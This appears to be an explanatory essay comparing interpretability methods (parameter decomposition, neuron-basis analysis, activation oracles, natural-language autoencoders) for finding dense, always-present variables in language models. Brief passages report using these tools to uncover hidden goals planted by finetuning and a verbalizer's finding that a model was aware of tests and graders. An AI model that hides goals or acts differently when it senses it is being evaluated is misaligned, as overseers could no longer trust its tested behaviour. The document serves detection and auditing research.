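Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the earliest parameter decomposition method, splits a model's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and uses gradients to estimate which components matter for each input. Each component is as large as the whole model, so the method takes a lot of compute. Stochastic parameter decomposition uses much smaller components and tests their importance by switching them off at random. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extends this to every attention and MLP matrix of a small language model, and adds an adversary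 that looks for the components that do the most damage when switched off.

Their method writes each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + ⋯ + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a subcomponent. Its output lies along u and is proportional to the incoming activation's component along v. The matrix Δ is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

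A second network estimates the importance g of each subcomponent on each token, between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a number m between g and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay fully on. If g is 0, the model's predictions should hardly change whether it is on, off or anywhere in between. The loss has three main ingredients:

- a penalty for any change in the model's predictions, both when the values of m are random and when the adversary chooses them
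- a penalty on the importance values, so that few subcomponents count as needed on each token
- a penalty on how often each subcomponent is needed, which grows slightly faster than the frequency itself

The frequency penalty is meant to break up subcomponents that combine unrelated mechanisms. It resembles the penalty Smith and colleagues tried for SAEs, so it could in principle encourage the method to split anything that is always in use.

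Such splitting is difficult because the predictions must stay the same whatever state the unneeded parts are in. Suppose training replaced one always-used subcomponent with two full copies, and marked copy A as needed on half of all tokens and copy B on the rest. On a token that needs only A, the multiplier for B can be anything from 0 to 1. The matrix would then apply the mechanism at between one and two times its proper strength, which would change the predictions. SAEs don't have this constraint, because an inactive latent contributes nothing.

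The evidence is consistent with this argument. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times their usual setting, the decomposition used about the same number each time. The number of latents in transcoders for the same model kept growing with dictionary size.

### Mechanisms used on every token

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents were ever in use, and each token needed 205 of them on average.

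Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. In layer 1, one subcomponent of the query matrix was important on 96.7% of tokens, and one subcomponent of the key matrix was important on 99.8%. Together, they made the model attend to the most recent tokens. Their combined effect was strongest at short distances, and removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent text, while removing most others had very little effect. The mechanism was spread over several attention heads, so studying single heads would have revealed only parts of it.

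A parameter decomposition can therefore find a mechanism that the model uses on every token. The decomposition also found an attention-key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and some common connecting words, which was important on 16% of tokens. It combined with the always-used query to direct attention to the last boundary in the text. Other subcomponents responded throughout computer code, or from an opening angle bracket to its matching closing bracket.

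Several always-used mechanisms in the same matrix would be a much harder case. For any number k,

u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ = u₁(v₁ − kv₂)ᵀ + (u₂ + ku₁)v₂ᵀ

Both sides have two subcomponents and add up to the same weights. If the model needs both mechanisms on every token, both sides also have the same importance values and frequency, so these penalties cannot distinguish them. The same ambiguity affects an SAE when one feature is always on. In a LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of its authors accepted that the method would have trouble separating many circuits that are all in use on every token. The author expected the task to become much more manageable once the circuits were not always in use, unless they were perfectly correlated.

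An example from the paper shows how easily an explanation can omit parts that the model always uses. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With all but six subcomponents switched off, the probability is 0.895. None of the six belongs to a query or key matrix, so the explanation omits a key-matrix subcomponent in layer 3 that is important on almost every token. When the adversary could partly switch on other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. An explanation that was also required to hold up against the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, including the one in layer 3.

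The full decomposition has a similar weakness. After 20 steps of adversarial search, its predictions were still reasonably close to the original model's (a divergence of 0.83), but after 160 steps the divergence was 25. Some subcomponents assigned low importance must therefore still matter in certain combinations. It is unclear how much robustness is enough, since an adversary with unlimited freedom could exploit harmless interference between unused parts.

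Even without an adversary, keeping only the subcomponents with non-zero importance raised the loss from the original model's 2.71 to 2.94, about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training.

The method also finds mechanisms rather than variables, so it can reveal which weights respond to a persona or a topic but does not list the states that an activation contains. For dispositions that come from finetuning, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing only the difference between the finetuned and original weights. This could suit a shift present on all text, because the original model would provide the contrast.

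### Individual neurons

Linsefors (2026), one of the method's developers, points out in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that the decomposition uses fewer MLP subcomponents than the model has MLP neurons, and takes this as one reason to think that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If that is right, the neurons could serve as the units of analysis. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so there is no dictionary to train, no reconstruction error and no sparsity penalty that could split or absorb a dense variable.

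Three groups have recently argued for a return to studying neurons. Their main results concern selective neurons, and how each group measured importance affects what its results can show about neurons that are active most of the time.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs. They found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, which is about as sparse as circuits built from SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse, partly because they used the MLP's output, where the contributions of all neurons are already mixed together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

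To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues replaced the activation of every neuron outside it with that neuron's average activation. This doesn't change a neuron that has the same activation on every input, so the circuit never has to include that neuron, however much later layers depend on it. In the main experiments, they also ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between singular and plural versions of a sentence, and a constant neuron scores zero on that measure. A small circuit therefore shows that few neurons distinguish singular from plural, but not how many provide a constant background.

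The most ambitious claim comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire. It estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron's two poles are much like an antipodal pair of latents. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages.

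That threshold matters even more for dense variables. In recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which has passed through a smooth gate, so it is almost never exactly zero. If someone looks only at strong activations, the neuron will seem selective, even if its weak activations track something on every token.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measured how much the weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. These two ranges cover 6% of tokens, less than the usual threshold for a dense latent.

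However, the test did not alter the model's shared expert, which processes every token. This exclusion matters because an always-active part is a natural place for a model to handle dense variables. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that counting the shared expert raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them for the same loss.

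The same study repeated the test on 23 models, including ordinary ones without experts. With the increase in loss fixed at 2.9%, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%. This means that the average neuron in the largest model was needed on 21.5% of tokens, more than twice the 10% threshold for a dense latent. By this measure, neurons in ordinary models are not especially sparse.

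However, setting a neuron to zero can also remove a constant that later layers depend on. A neuron whose activation is always 2 carries no information about the text, yet this test would count it as needed on every token, while the Transluce test would never count it. Repeating the experiment with average activations in place of zeros would show how many neurons are frequently needed for the information they carry and how many only supply a constant.

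Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) focuses on neurons' outputs, which it translates into words using a technique called the J-lens. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in texts about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate it does not mention John, but the neuron's output makes sense in both cases.

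Reading outputs might also help with dense neurons. These are active most of the time, so the texts that activate them are unlikely to have much in common. But this works only if the output can be put into words, which may not be possible for a neuron that adjusts confidence or tracks position.

The practical results resemble those for SAEs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labels, but steered models about as well as trained methods. Comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with its counterpart in the original model also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors.

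### Describing activations in words

Several recent methods train a language model to turn activations into text, because text can mention a concept that is always present as easily as a rare one.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. During training, it receives an activation in place of an ordinary token vector, followed by a question. The researchers know the right answer because they know the text that produced the activation, such as an instruction to play a certain character. After training the oracle on enough varied examples, they can ask about things not in the training data, such as whether a finetuned model has a hidden goal. They can ask about concepts of any density, but they have to think of the question, and the oracle may give a fluent answer even if the activation doesn't contain the information needed to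 answer it.

A natural-language autoencoder has the same structure as an SAE, with a passage of text in place of the sparse code, and it needs no questions or labels. One model, the verbalizer, writes a short description of an activation. A second model reconstructs the activation from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate.

Describing activations in text removes the penalty on frequent concepts, but constant states remain a problem. If every activation in the training data contains the same state, the model that rebuilds activations from the text can learn to add that state every time, as an SAE's bias does. Mentioning the state then does not improve the reconstruction, so training does not reward the verbalizer for mentioning it. This problem should not arise for a state that is constant in one conversation but absent from most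 of the training data.

The clearest results on background states come from Claude Mythos Preview, where Anthropic's verbalizer found signs that the model was aware of tests and graders. Anthropic's probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, and there is no independent record of the model's state to show which was right.

Researchers can check such descriptions in several ways, none of which is sufficient alone:

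- **Known answers.** A team can finetune a model to have a particular secret or habit, then see whether the descriptions reveal it. Success on planted secrets might not carry over to states that arise naturally.
- **Reconstruction.** If the rebuilt activation is accurate, the description as a whole contains useful information. It can still include false details that the second model ignores. Deleting one statement and measuring the error again would show whether that statement contributed anything.
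- **A reader without activations.** Another model can guess the same state from the transcript alone. If its guesses are as good, the description may be an inference from the text.
- **Interventions.** If a description mentions a grader, removing the corresponding part of the activation should change the model's behavior.

Models may also be unable to put some of what they represent into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) distinguishes a privileged set of representations that a model can report and reason with from a much larger volume of automatic processing. Its J-lens technique surfaces concepts that a model is ready to verbalize. Position and grammar seem more likely to belong to the automatic processing, so such a method could miss them even though they affect almost every prediction. A trained verbalizer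 has a better chance of capturing them because its training rewards any information that helps reconstruct the activation.

### The methods compared

| Method | Labels needed | Dense variables shown | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages by position and text | None beyond position and text | Position, topic | Bundles everything that lasts for a whole text |
| Difference of class means | Yes, or contrasting prompts | Assistant persona, character traits | Includes anything correlated with the label |
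| Linear probe | Yes | Position, part of speech | Finds only named concepts, and can steer badly |
| Principal components | None | Character count and assistant persona, after averaging | Mixes concepts that share variance |
| Parameter decomposition | None | Attention to recent tokens and text boundaries | Cannot separate several always-used mechanisms in one matrix |
| Individual neurons | None | No clear case yet | Results depend on how a test treats weak or constant activations |
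| Activation oracle | Questions with known answers | Finetuned goals and personas, in principle | Fluent answers without evidence |
| Natural-language autoencoder | None | Awareness of tests and graders | False details, and silence about constant states |
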